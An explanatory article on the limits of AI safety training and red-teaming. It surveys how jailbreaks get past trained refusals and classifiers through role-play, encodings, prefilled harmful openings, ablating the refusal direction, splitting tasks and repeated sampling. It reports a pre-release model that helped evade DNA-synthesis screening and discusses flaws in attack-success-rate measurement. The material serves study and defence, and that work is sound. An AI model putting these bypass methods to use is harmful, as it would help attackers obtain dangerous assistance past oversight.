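# The limits of safety fine-tuning and red-teaming: how testers still get past AI models' constraints, and what published safety work shows

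## Safety training, safeguards and red-teaming: what they are

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, try to stop people from using them to do serious harm. They train the model to refuse requests for help with things such as building a weapon or breaking into a computer, and they add filters, monitoring and account bans. Technical measures like these are called safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Universal jailbreaks worry developers most, because someone planning a long and dangerous project has many questions and would otherwise need a new jailbreak for each.

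Users have reported bypasses since the first mass-market chatbots of 2022 and 2023. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes a famous role-play prompt in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that developers have since blocked. It warns that role-play can still work, particularly when attackers combine it with other techniques.

### How a model learns to refuse

In the main training run, the developer adjusts a language model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to make it better at predicting the next word in an enormous body of writing. This task doesn't reward refusing, so a model at this stage tends to respond to a dangerous question with whatever text would plausibly come next, which may well be an answer. Refusal comes from safety fine-tuning, which is training after the main run that teaches the model to refuse or redirect harmful requests.

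The older way to do this relies on human feedback. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and people pick the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict those preferences, uses it to score new answers in bulk, and adjusts the original model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If the raters reliably prefer a polite refusal to a recipe for poison, the model learns to refuse similar prompts.

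Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers also use AI feedback. The developer writes a set of principles and has a model judge answers against them. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, introduced a version of this in 2022 and calls its list of principles a constitution. People still make the value judgements, but they make them when they write the principles, and a badly worded principle affects every answer the model grades by it.

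In deliberative alignment, a method from OpenAI, the developer teaches a model the text of the safety rules and trains it to work out which ones apply before it answers. This reasoning can reveal that an innocent-looking question is really a request for something forbidden. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls such techniques helpful but not a complete solution.

Models can be trained to answer a harmful request safely instead of refusing it outright. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* lists as its first defence training the model to refuse harmful requests "or safely respond" to them, for instance by explaining the general science and leaving out the practical detail. Part of the reason is to avoid over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. A model that refused every question about viruses would be very hard to misuse, but it would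 be useless to virologists.

### One request and the layers it meets

Defence in depth means using several barriers so that a breach of one is not a disaster. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, applies the idea to a model's whole life, with sealed-off computing environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use the model, and protections against misuse once outsiders can reach it.

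Suppose a member of the public asks an AI model for help getting an order for dangerous DNA past DNA-synthesis companies' checks. A classifier may check the request first. This is a separate and usually smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks harmful ones. It fails when a request's harmful purpose is hidden. GAO describes attackers who disguise malicious instructions as harmless input, and others who move towards their goal in small steps so that they never have to ask directly. The developer also has to decide how strict the classifier should be, because a setting that caught every disguised request would also block many harmless requests from biology students.

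If the classifier lets the request through, the model's own training is the next barrier. That barrier failed badly in a test in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI had given SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, early access to several configurations of its new flagship model. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with the biological classifiers switched off refused only 2.1% of requests in a test of this kind of help. Earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. In some cases the model swapped the dangerous DNA sequence for a harmless one but still helped with the evasion. SecureBio gives this limited credit, since a user could then apply the same help to the harmful sequence.

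A classifier may also check the answer before the user sees it. This helps with disguised questions, because the answer often reveals what the question was about. It is less effective when the answer looks innocent by itself, as advice developed using a harmless sequence might. In SecureBio's test, all three configurations with the full production safeguards blocked every request.

Monitoring works more slowly and tracks behaviour over many requests. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a page for businesses that build on its GPT-5 model, describes how the company sorts requests by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access. OpenAI can also block one user of an outside application without shutting down the application.

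A week's delay gives an attacker who needs only one answer plenty of time. For biological weapons, though, *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, cites OpenAI research suggesting that a successful attempt would probably take repeated questions over weeks or months, which gives the company time to notice. A banned user can open a new account, and OpenAI asks the businesses that use its models to prevent this.

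Multiplying the separate failure rates of a classifier and a model tends to overstate the protection they give together. Suppose that, tested separately, the classifier misses one harmful request in ten and the model answers one in ten. Multiplying these rates gives one in a hundred, but that is correct only if the model also answers one in ten of the requests the classifier missed. It may well answer more of them, because a disguise good enough to get past the classifier may also get past the model.

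Layers can also be missing. SecureBio points out that a jailbreak may bypass the classifiers and that a developer may disable them for customers with trusted access, and in either case only the trained refusal remains. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, whoever runs the model decides whether to use any filters.

### Red-teaming and the system card

Red-teaming is testing a system by acting as an attacker. The name comes from military war games, in which American "blue teams" fought an enemy "red team", and it reached AI through cybersecurity. After holding a workshop on AI testing in December 2024, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described a typical exercise in which testers learn what the model is not supposed to do, then prompt it repeatedly, changing strategy as they go.

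The participants acknowledged that the field had no agreed best practices. A company selling a product may have its testers look for false statements and banned content, while a national security body wants to know about weapons. Two exercises called red-teaming can therefore have almost nothing in common, and readers learn very little from a company's statement that it red-teamed a model unless it also says who did the testing and what they were looking for.

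Developers' own staff do some of this work. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) also lists a network of outside red-teamers, the US and UK government institutes, public competitions and a bug bounty, which is a standing offer to pay people who report flaws. The UK AI Security Institute has studied more than 30 advanced systems since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, though the expert effort needed for a jailbreak differed by a factor of 40 between two models released six months apart.

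A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves much less, because the next tester may be more skilled or luckier. CSET complains that people nevertheless treat red-teaming as a guarantee, and suggests testing an unguarded version of the model alongside the guarded one. SecureBio was able to do this with GPT-6.2 Astra. The unguarded variant refused nothing and scored 69.8% on the screening-evasion test, so the model was clearly capable of the task, and the safeguards caused the refusals elsewhere.

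Red-teaming makes a model safer only if the developer acts on the results, as OpenAI did here. SecureBio got access on October 26, 2026, and sent preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test, even with the classifiers off. The public release followed on November 17.

People outside the company usually learn about such tests from the system card, a report that the developer publishes with a model and that includes safety test results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one section on static jailbreak tests, which use a fixed list of attacks, and another on attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation. It also covers outside evaluations by the UK institute and Apollo Research, but these concern the model's own conduct and how well people can monitor it, rather than misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*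 (2026) has a section on threat modelling, an account of who might attack, what they want, and what skill, money and access they have.

Developers do report unwelcome results in these documents. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's admission that it changed where the two new models refuse high-risk requests after seeing "regressions in jailbreak resistance". But the developer writes the card and decides how much detail to give. A tester who publishes separately, as SecureBio did two weeks after the release, gives readers something to check the card against.

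### Policy, training, tests and product

A company's policy, the behaviour its training rewards, the behaviour its tests measure, and the responses users receive can all differ, even for the same model at the same time. People often conflate them when arguing about AI safety.

OpenAI's Model Spec, first issued in 2024, is a good example of a policy: a public document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and the other four are harm minimization, honesty with transparency, support for people's own agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises harm minimization as respecting firm safety boundaries and taking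 account of an action's foreseeable consequences. A "chain of command" settles conflicts between instructions. OpenAI's hard rules come first, so the model should refuse to help a user make a bomb, whatever else the conversation contains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

All of this describes a goal, so a strict policy is weak evidence that the model itself is strict. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that it usually aims the document zero to three months ahead of its models' present behaviour, and that the models "do not yet fully reflect" it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports the same admission about the October version.

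Training rewards answers that score well on the prompts the developer thought to include, which is a narrower goal than following the policy. OpenAI gives several reasons why a trained model can fall short of the policy. Training can lag behind changes to the policy document or accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts it, and it can never cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in new situations. The last two problems matter most for jailbreaks, because attackers look for situations that training missed.

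*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses a sample of prompts to measure compliance with its Model Spec. Each model answered 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the document. Another model graded every answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o, an older model, complied 72% of the time, and GPT-5 Thinking 89%.

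The prompts cover everything in the Spec that concerns text, including whether a chatbot told to answer only in a single haiku sticks to one when the user asks for three. They are everyday requests, with no attempt to trick the model, so the second figure does not mean that the safeguards work 89% of the time. Guo and Wolfe also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such requests occur in real use.

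The model is only one part of the product that users receive. The early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that refused 2.1% of SecureBio's requests ran on the same underlying model as configurations that blocked all of them. Testing the model alone would have greatly understated how well the product blocked such requests for ordinary customers, but it would have been the relevant test for customers whose classifiers OpenAI had switched off under trusted access.

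## Theory: why trained refusals can be got around

Most theories of jailbreaks cover only the model's trained refusals, not the classifiers and monitoring around them. These theories make quite different assumptions, and the most mathematical ones are not the best supported.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two explanations for why trained refusals fail, and researchers still use both. One is competing objectives. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these aims can conflict. An attacker can accompany a harmful request with innocent-looking instructions about the form of the answer that, if followed, make a refusal hard to phrase.

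Trained refusals can also fail because of mismatched generalisation. The main training run includes such varied text that a model picks up abilities no safety example covers. For instance, it may learn to read an obscure encoding without ever seeing a refusal to a request written in it.

The team tried 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models in spring 2023, using 32 harmful requests from the developers' own red-teaming. For every request, at least one method worked on each model. The team then tried its three best methods on 317 new requests that it had not looked at while designing the attacks. At least one of the three worked on 96% of these requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

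The controls are more informative than these totals. One attack told GPT-4 not to use the usual wording of a refusal, and GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 25% of requests. When the researchers reversed these instructions and left the rest of the prompt alone, the figure fell to zero. So the attack worked because of the instructions, not because the prompt was long or odd.

Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but other kinds of attack still worked. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model than GPT-4, mostly failed to understand requests written in one encoding, while GPT-4 understood them and answered about a third. GPT-4's greater ability had created a new vulnerability, and Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data would not fix such vulnerabilities unless safety training also became broader.

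The particular models discussed here are now out of date. The explanations were also rather loose. Almost any successful jailbreak contains some instruction that the model was trained to follow, so "competing objectives" is easy to invoke after the fact. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could confirm their ideas only indirectly because they could not see inside the companies' models. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the two explanations a "prominent hypothesis".

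Mismatched generalisation has since gained better support. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports confirming it with combinations of known attacks. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) tested it more carefully in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*. They rewrote questions using a simple reversible rule that kept the meaning but produced text unlike any ordinary language. They then taught models to work in the new form and compared how well usefulness and refusal carried over.

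OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini could not read the new form at first, so it scored zero on everything written in it, including harmful requests. After fine-tuning, its scores on tests of general knowledge, science and mathematics were within ten percentage points of its plain-text scores, but it answered 74.3% of harmful requests, compared with 13.3% in plain text. If refusal depended only on what a request means, it should have carried over to the new form about as well as mathematical ability did.

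The fine-tuning data in this experiment included some harmful examples in the new form, which may have taught the model to comply. Li and colleagues report that the gap can appear without such examples. They also tested two models that learned the form from examples in the prompt, with no change to their parameters. The share of harmful requests answered rose from 2.3% to 43.0% for Gemini 3 Flash, and from zero to 12.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet. The difference between the two models suggests that mismatched generalisation is a matter of degree and that developers can reduce it.

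### Refusals that are only a few words deep

Another explanation is that safety fine-tuning may mainly change how a model begins its answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. The probability of a complete harmful answer is therefore the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Suppose training cuts the probability of the first token to one in a thousand but leaves the probability of the rest at 90%. The model will almost never give the harmful answer when simply asked for it, but if something gets it past the first token, it has a 90% chance of completing the answer.

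Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety fine-tuning tends to change mainly the first few words of a model's answer. Their explanation is plausible. People who write example answers for training do not start explaining how to build a bomb and then break off to refuse, so the examples do not show the model how to stop partway. Reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores the model's own answers, has a similar gap. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, the scoring rarely corrects what would follow a harmful opening.

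Researchers tested versions of Meta's Llama-2 and Google's Gemma that had received no safety training. Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of a set of 330 harmful instructions. When the researchers forced its answers to begin with a short apology and refusal, the figure dropped to 2.1%, because text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one. For Gemma, it dropped from 85.4% to 1.0%. These few opening words made the models look almost as safe as models with safety training. The researchers then compared versions with and without safety training, token by token, on harmful answers and found that they differed mostly over the first few tokens.

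The safety-trained Llama-2 produced harmful output 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given 40. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. When the researchers repeated this kind of attack but kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values, the rate stayed below 5%.

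They also tried a repair, which is the best evidence that shallowness is a cause and not just a symptom. They fine-tuned the model on artificial examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. Success rates against the repaired model were much lower:

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
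| Machine-generated text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's general usefulness barely changed. The third row shows a limit to the theory, however. The attack still works 18.4% of the time against a deeper refusal, so either it exploits some other weakness or the repair was incomplete. Fine-tuning on harmful data could also still undo the repaired model's safety.

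These were small models from 2023 and 2024, and the finding may not carry over to models that reason before they answer. In deliberative alignment, the model can decide to refuse during its reasoning, well before the first word the user sees. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a similar defence in which the model writes an assessment and an explicit decision before its response. This spreads the effect of the training across the whole assessment instead of concentrating it in the opening words of a refusal. Shallowness seems to be more a result of particular training methods than a general property of language models.

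### A direction for refusal

Researchers with access to a model's parameters can also study how it represents refusal internally. A model represents a prompt as long lists of numbers called activations. A "direction" is a pattern of change across those numbers, and many researchers think models represent concepts as directions.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a pattern in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. They did this at many points in the model and kept the most effective direction. Erasing it made the models stop refusing most harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example,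 a Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous.

The team then removed the direction permanently by editing the parameters. On a standard set of 159 harmful tasks, the edited Qwen 7B complied with 79.2%. The edited Llama-2 7B complied with only 22.6% when it ran with its default system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation), but with 79.9% without it. Anyone able to edit the parameters can also delete the system prompt, so the higher figure is the relevant one for misuse.

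An ordinary chatbot user cannot edit activations, so this directly threatens only open-weight models. It is indirectly relevant to other systems because Arditi and colleagues found that one well-known kind of jailbreak, in which a computer search generates text to add to the request, works partly by suppressing the same direction.

Later researchers have disputed that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a paper on safety across languages, summarises two of the replies. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that recognising harm and refusing are separate mechanisms, so a model may still represent a request as harmful while a jailbreak suppresses its refusal. If that holds widely, a monitor that reads activations could catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse.

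Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, partly reconcile the two sides. They computed directions for 11 sets of prompts that a model might decline, including hate speech, requests for missing information and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions were clearly different, with a typical similarity of 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Yet pushing a model along any of them had much the same effect, making it refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. Erasing the safety direction had less uniform effects, and the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the prompts in the non-safety sets. So refusal has a complicated structure, but someone with access to a model's activations can still crudely control much of it.

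### Refusal-escape directions and the cost of removing them

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) argue in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* that making refusal perfectly robust may conflict with keeping a model useful. They treat a prompt as a point in a continuous space of numbers and ask which small movements would push the model from refusing towards answering. They exclude movements that lower the model's estimate of how harmful the request is. The remaining directions, called refusal-escape directions, make the model more likely to answer without changing that estimate.

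Ideally, the decision to refuse would depend only on the harm, and no such direction would exist. Chen and colleagues trace the directions to the model's components and show that some of their sources vanish only under very restrictive conditions. The model's main layers would have to cancel these sources exactly for harmful requests while still working normally for harmless ones.

The proof that the two jobs can conflict relies on a strong form of smoothness called "real-analytic", which means that a function's values on any small patch determine its values across the whole connected region around that patch. Exact cancellation over a patch of harmful prompts would therefore determine what the same layers do for nearby harmless prompts. Unless that happens to be the right behavior for the harmless prompts, no choice of parameters can do both jobs.

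The result depends heavily on the word "exact". A real-analytic function can be practically zero in one place and enormous in another. For example, e^(50x) is smaller than 10^−21 everywhere below x = −1 and larger than 10^21 at x = 1. A developer would be satisfied with refusal-escape directions that were practically zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that partial suppression may be enough, and that they have not proved that real models meet the theorem's condition. Users also have to type tokens, and a direction in continuous space need not correspond to any text.

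They tested the idea on five open-weight models and five kinds of attack, with 100 successful jailbreaks for each combination. Nearly all of the local movement from refusal to answer ran along their estimated escape direction. However, they derived the estimate from the same pair of prompts they then analysed, which makes the result less striking. A comparison with failed attacks would be a stronger test, but they leave it to future work.

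### Rare behaviour as a question of odds

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, ignore the model's internals and consider only the probabilities that it gives to text. They write the model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad part before anyone has typed anything. Safety training makes α small. The theorem needs three conditions:

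- α is greater than zero.
- The bad part behaves badly after every prompt. On a scale from −1 to +1, its average score is never above some negative number γ.
- The two parts stay distinguishable. In text drawn from the bad part, each new sentence favours the bad part over the good one by more than a fixed amount β on average (in natural logarithms), however much text has come before.

Given these, for any small margin ε there is a prompt after which the whole model's average score is below γ + ε. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

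(1/β) × (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

The argument uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability from evidence. The prompt is evidence about which part of the mixture is generating the text. The odds of the bad part after the prompt equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times more likely the prompt is under the bad part than under the good one. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each piece of text adds its own amount to the log-odds.

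Suppose α is one in a million and each token of a well-chosen prompt adds 0.5 to the log-odds. (Wolf and colleagues count sentences, but tokens make the arithmetic easier to follow.) The log-odds start at about −13.8 and reach zero, or even odds, after 13.8 ÷ 0.5 = 27.6 tokens, which rounds up to 28.

| Tokens in the prompt | Log-odds of the bad part | Its share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13.8 | 0.0001% |
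| 10 | −8.8 | 0.015% |
| 20 | −3.8 | 2.2% |
| 28 | +0.2 | 55% |
| 40 | +6.2 | 99.8% |

Making the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer, from one in a million to one in a billion, raises the break-even point only from 28 tokens to 42. So, under the theorem, training that makes harmful output very rare in ordinary use gives little protection against somebody who can choose the prompt.

Some common defences force the attacker to write a longer prompt but don't remove the problem. A protective system prompt adds to the length needed roughly in proportion to the length of the system prompt. In a conversation, the model's refusals count as evidence for the good part, so the attacker has to write more to outweigh them. Generating n answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only (ln n)/β sentences.

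The third condition is the most questionable. A constant 0.5 per token must eventually overcome any starting odds, but a shrinking contribution may not. If the first token adds 0.5 and each later token adds 5% less than the one before, the total can never exceed 10, so the log-odds, which start at −13.8, never reach zero. Safety training might have a similar effect. If a model has learned the pattern "harmful request, then refusal", harmful requests are also likely under its good part, so seeing one is weak evidence for the bad part.

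Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They could not extract a real "bad part" from it, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used the copy's output as prompts. The original model began to behave badly after about three sentences, close to what their estimates of α and β predicted, and a protective system prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. But they tested only for disagreeable personality and hostility to immigration, and scored one sentence at a time, so their results do not show that such prompts could get a correct and complete answer to a dangerous technical question.

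### Limits on filtering

Classifiers around the model do not depend on its trained refusals, but they have their own theoretical limits. Wei and colleagues noted that a filter cannot flag a request written in an encoding it cannot read, even when the stronger model behind it can answer. They called for "safety-capability parity", in which safeguards are as sophisticated as the model they protect. That takes a lot of computation if the safeguard has to run on every request.

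Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved a related theorem in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025). If certain cryptographic problems are hard, there are models for which an attacker can easily write harmful prompts that no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones. For example, an attacker could hide a message in a puzzle that the model has enough computing power to solve, but a filter that uses much less computing does not. Ball, Gluch and colleagues also described a setting in which filtering the model's answers is intractable.

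The proof establishes its result only for some models, and it does not show that any commercial chatbot is among them. A developer could also respond bluntly by blocking whatever the filter cannot read. This would inconvenience some legitimate users, but perhaps not many.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov et al., 2023) makes an argument that is harder to answer. An attacker can divide a forbidden task into harmless questions, ask them separately and combine the answers. A filter that judges one exchange at a time won't detect this, and blocking the individual questions would mean refusing many legitimate requests. Account monitoring may catch the combination, but not if the attacker spreads the questions over several accounts or several companies' models. However, the attacker has to know how to divide the task and reassemble the results, and someone with that much knowledge may gain less from the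 model.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) that whether an output is harmful often depends on information the model doesn't have. A fraudulent email asking an employee to follow a link can have the same wording as a genuine one, and the harm comes from the link and the sender's purpose. They would therefore put much of the defence elsewhere, such as in systems that scan incoming email. This argument is convincing for text with many innocent uses, but less so for information that is dangerous in almost anybody's hands, such as a way to get a dangerous DNA order past a supplier's checks. Refusing nearly all requests for such information does little harm.

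### From existence to cost

An attacker needs to find a working prompt, and a proof that one exists may not help much. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^140 possible prompts of 28 tokens, far too many to try blindly. Wolf and colleagues' construction avoids the search by drawing text from the bad part of the model, or from a fine-tuned stand-in for it, which an ordinary user does not have. Their theorem also cannot distinguish a weak system from a strong one, as testing can. The UK AI Security Institute tested two models, one of which took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other, yet both could satisfy the theorem's conditions.

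A theory of repeated attempts helps estimate how much effort it takes to get past a refusal. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 1%, that gives 63% after 100 attempts. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, refines this by letting p vary between requests and between random alterations of the same request. The easy requests tend to succeed early, leaving a growing share of harder ones, so the improvement from further attempts does not follow the simple power law that earlier researchers had reported. Biroli fitted the statistical model's five parameters on at most 100 alterations per request and predicted success rates at up to 10,000.

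The tests used small open-weight models, and most of the tests added random noise directly to the numbers that represent the prompt, which a chatbot user cannot do. The theory also leaves out attackers who learn from each failure, and it sets no limit on the number of attempts, although real services do. If a developer closes the account after ten attempts, the attacker with a 1% chance each time succeeds about 10% of the time instead of 63%. After that, the effort required depends on how hard it is to open another account, which none of these theories includes.

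## What an attack success rate measures

Testers usually measure how well a model resists jailbreaks by its attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as having produced forbidden output. They take a list of harmful requests, apply an attack to each, send the resulting prompts to the model and pass its answers to the judge, which can be a person but is usually another AI model.

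Researchers routinely compare attack success rates to argue that one model is safer than another or that a new attack beats an old one. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rates often don't support such conclusions.

### What the number estimates

They compare an attack success rate to the survival rate in a drug trial, which doctors care about because it estimates how other patients would do. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would be misleading, however many patients took part. An attack success rate is also an estimate, so a model's answers to 100 sample requests matter mainly for what they imply about untested requests.

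The quantity that testers want to estimate, which Chouldechova and colleagues call α, is the chance that an attack achieves its goal. It has no definite value until somebody specifies a threat model, which in their framework has three parts. Testers can't observe any of these directly, so they use substitutes:

| What defines the true quantity | What the tester uses instead |
|---|---|
| A success criterion, s: which answers really count as harmful | A judge, J |
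| A distribution of goals, 𝒟: what attackers ask for, and how often | A list of sample requests, D |
| Conditions, C: the attacker's access, resources and number of tries | One attack, run on one configuration of the system |

Two attack success rates are comparable if the quantities they estimate are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and the rates measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity). A bigger sample reduces random error but doesn't help with either condition.

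An attack success rate can depend on the system prompt. Anthropic found that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the system prompt on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site. A rate measured without those instructions is therefore a poor guide to the model's behavior on the site, and a rate measured on the site is a poor guide to its behavior without them.

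The word "attack" in "attack success rate" can mean either a request or a single attempt at one. Suppose a tester tries six disguises on each of 100 requests, and exactly one disguise works for each request. The success rate is 100% if the tester counts requests and 17% if the tester counts attempts. Most researchers count requests. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, counts attempts. Readers who miss this difference will overestimate how safe the models in that study are compared with models in other papers.

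### One try and many tries

Suppose system A gives a harmful answer to any harmful request 2% of the time. System B always gives a harmful answer to 10% of harmful requests and never to the rest. If A's answers are independent, the expected share of requests that get at least one harmful answer from A in n tries is 1 − 0.98^n.

| Tries per request | System A has failed on | System B has failed on |
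|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 10% |
| 6 | 11.4% | 10% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 10% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 10% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 10% |

A looks five times as safe as B on one try, but less safe than B from the sixth try on. The one-try rate is relevant to a casual user who gives up after a refusal, and the many-try rate to someone who has a particular goal and keeps going. B's weaknesses are also easier for a developer to find and fix, because they show up every time.

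Published comparisons have mixed the two kinds of rate. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a 2023 paper that reported a success rate of 89% for a new attack on a Llama 2 model, compared with 31% for an established attack. The new attack tried 49 variations of the settings that control how the model picks its words and generated eight answers with each, or 392 per request. A scoring model then selected the most promising answer for the judge. The established attack, a computer search for text to add to the request, generated one answer per request. If each answer had a 1% chance of success, 392 answers would include at least one success 98% of the time. The gap between 89% and 31% is therefore very weak evidence of which attack is better.

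Chouldechova and colleagues then reran part of the experiment, drawing 49 answers per request under each setting. The one-try success rate stayed at about 20% under nearly all the settings, but the share of requests with at least one success rose with the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on a given try, while others went from practically no chance of success to a small one. In effect, a higher temperature made the model less like system B and more like system A.

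This suggests that any new jailbreak should be compared with simply asking the plain question many times. Chouldechova and colleagues put 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high temperature, and got at least one success on 83% of them. An earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods had reported 88% for the best method on this model and less than 60% for many of the others. That comparison used about 50 tries for each method but only one for the plain question. The two teams used different judges, so 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable. Still, much of the jailbreaks' apparent effectiveness may have come from the extra tries.

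In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) got a similar result at an ordinary temperature. They gave the same model 50 harmful requests with no jailbreak. Their strictest check on content found no successes when they made each request once, but at least one success for half of the requests when they made each one 100 times. A rough check by hand put that second figure at 42%.

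They also reversed a ranking by changing the number of tries. Against Vicuna 7B, another small model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests, and one that uses a fictional scenario succeeded on 32%. The rewriting attack could draw up to 25 answers per request, while the fictional scenario got only one. When each was limited to five, the fictional scenario succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. The new limit also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

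An attacker can also switch between versions of an attack. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), the best of three versions of one attack succeeded on 69% of requests to a small open-weight model, but at least one of the three succeeded on 88%. A paper that reported only the best version would leave out successful attacks on almost a fifth of the requests.

Some developers now publish attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. VentureBeat reports figures on prompt injection from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. This differs from a user's jailbreak, but repeated attempts can raise the success rate of both. When the model was operating a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.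 The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the success rate would have reached 79% after eight attempts. It took about 200, which suggests that some targets were much harder than others and that Opus 4.6 falls somewhere between system A and system B. This can't be inferred from the one-attempt rate alone.

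### Which requests are on the list

Another problem with the comparison of 17 jailbreak methods was that the models "failed" on 31% to 52% of the 160 requests even with no jailbreak, and on 80% to 94% in some categories. Unless the models were extremely unsafe, something was wrong with the requests.

Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless. One was for tips on using adult dating apps, and another was about how subscriptions to adult websites work. They also compared the ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's usage policy at the time. Answering one would clearly have broken the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Several were only questions about whether the model *could* help with, say, political lobbying, so a truthful yes might count as a jailbreak. The original researchers had reported success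 rates of over 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's rules.

Comparing rates between categories is also risky. If a model fails on 60% of requests about fraud and 20% of those about weapons, it may be worse at refusing fraud, or the fraud requests may be milder. The comparison would make more sense if testers drew both sets from requests people actually make.

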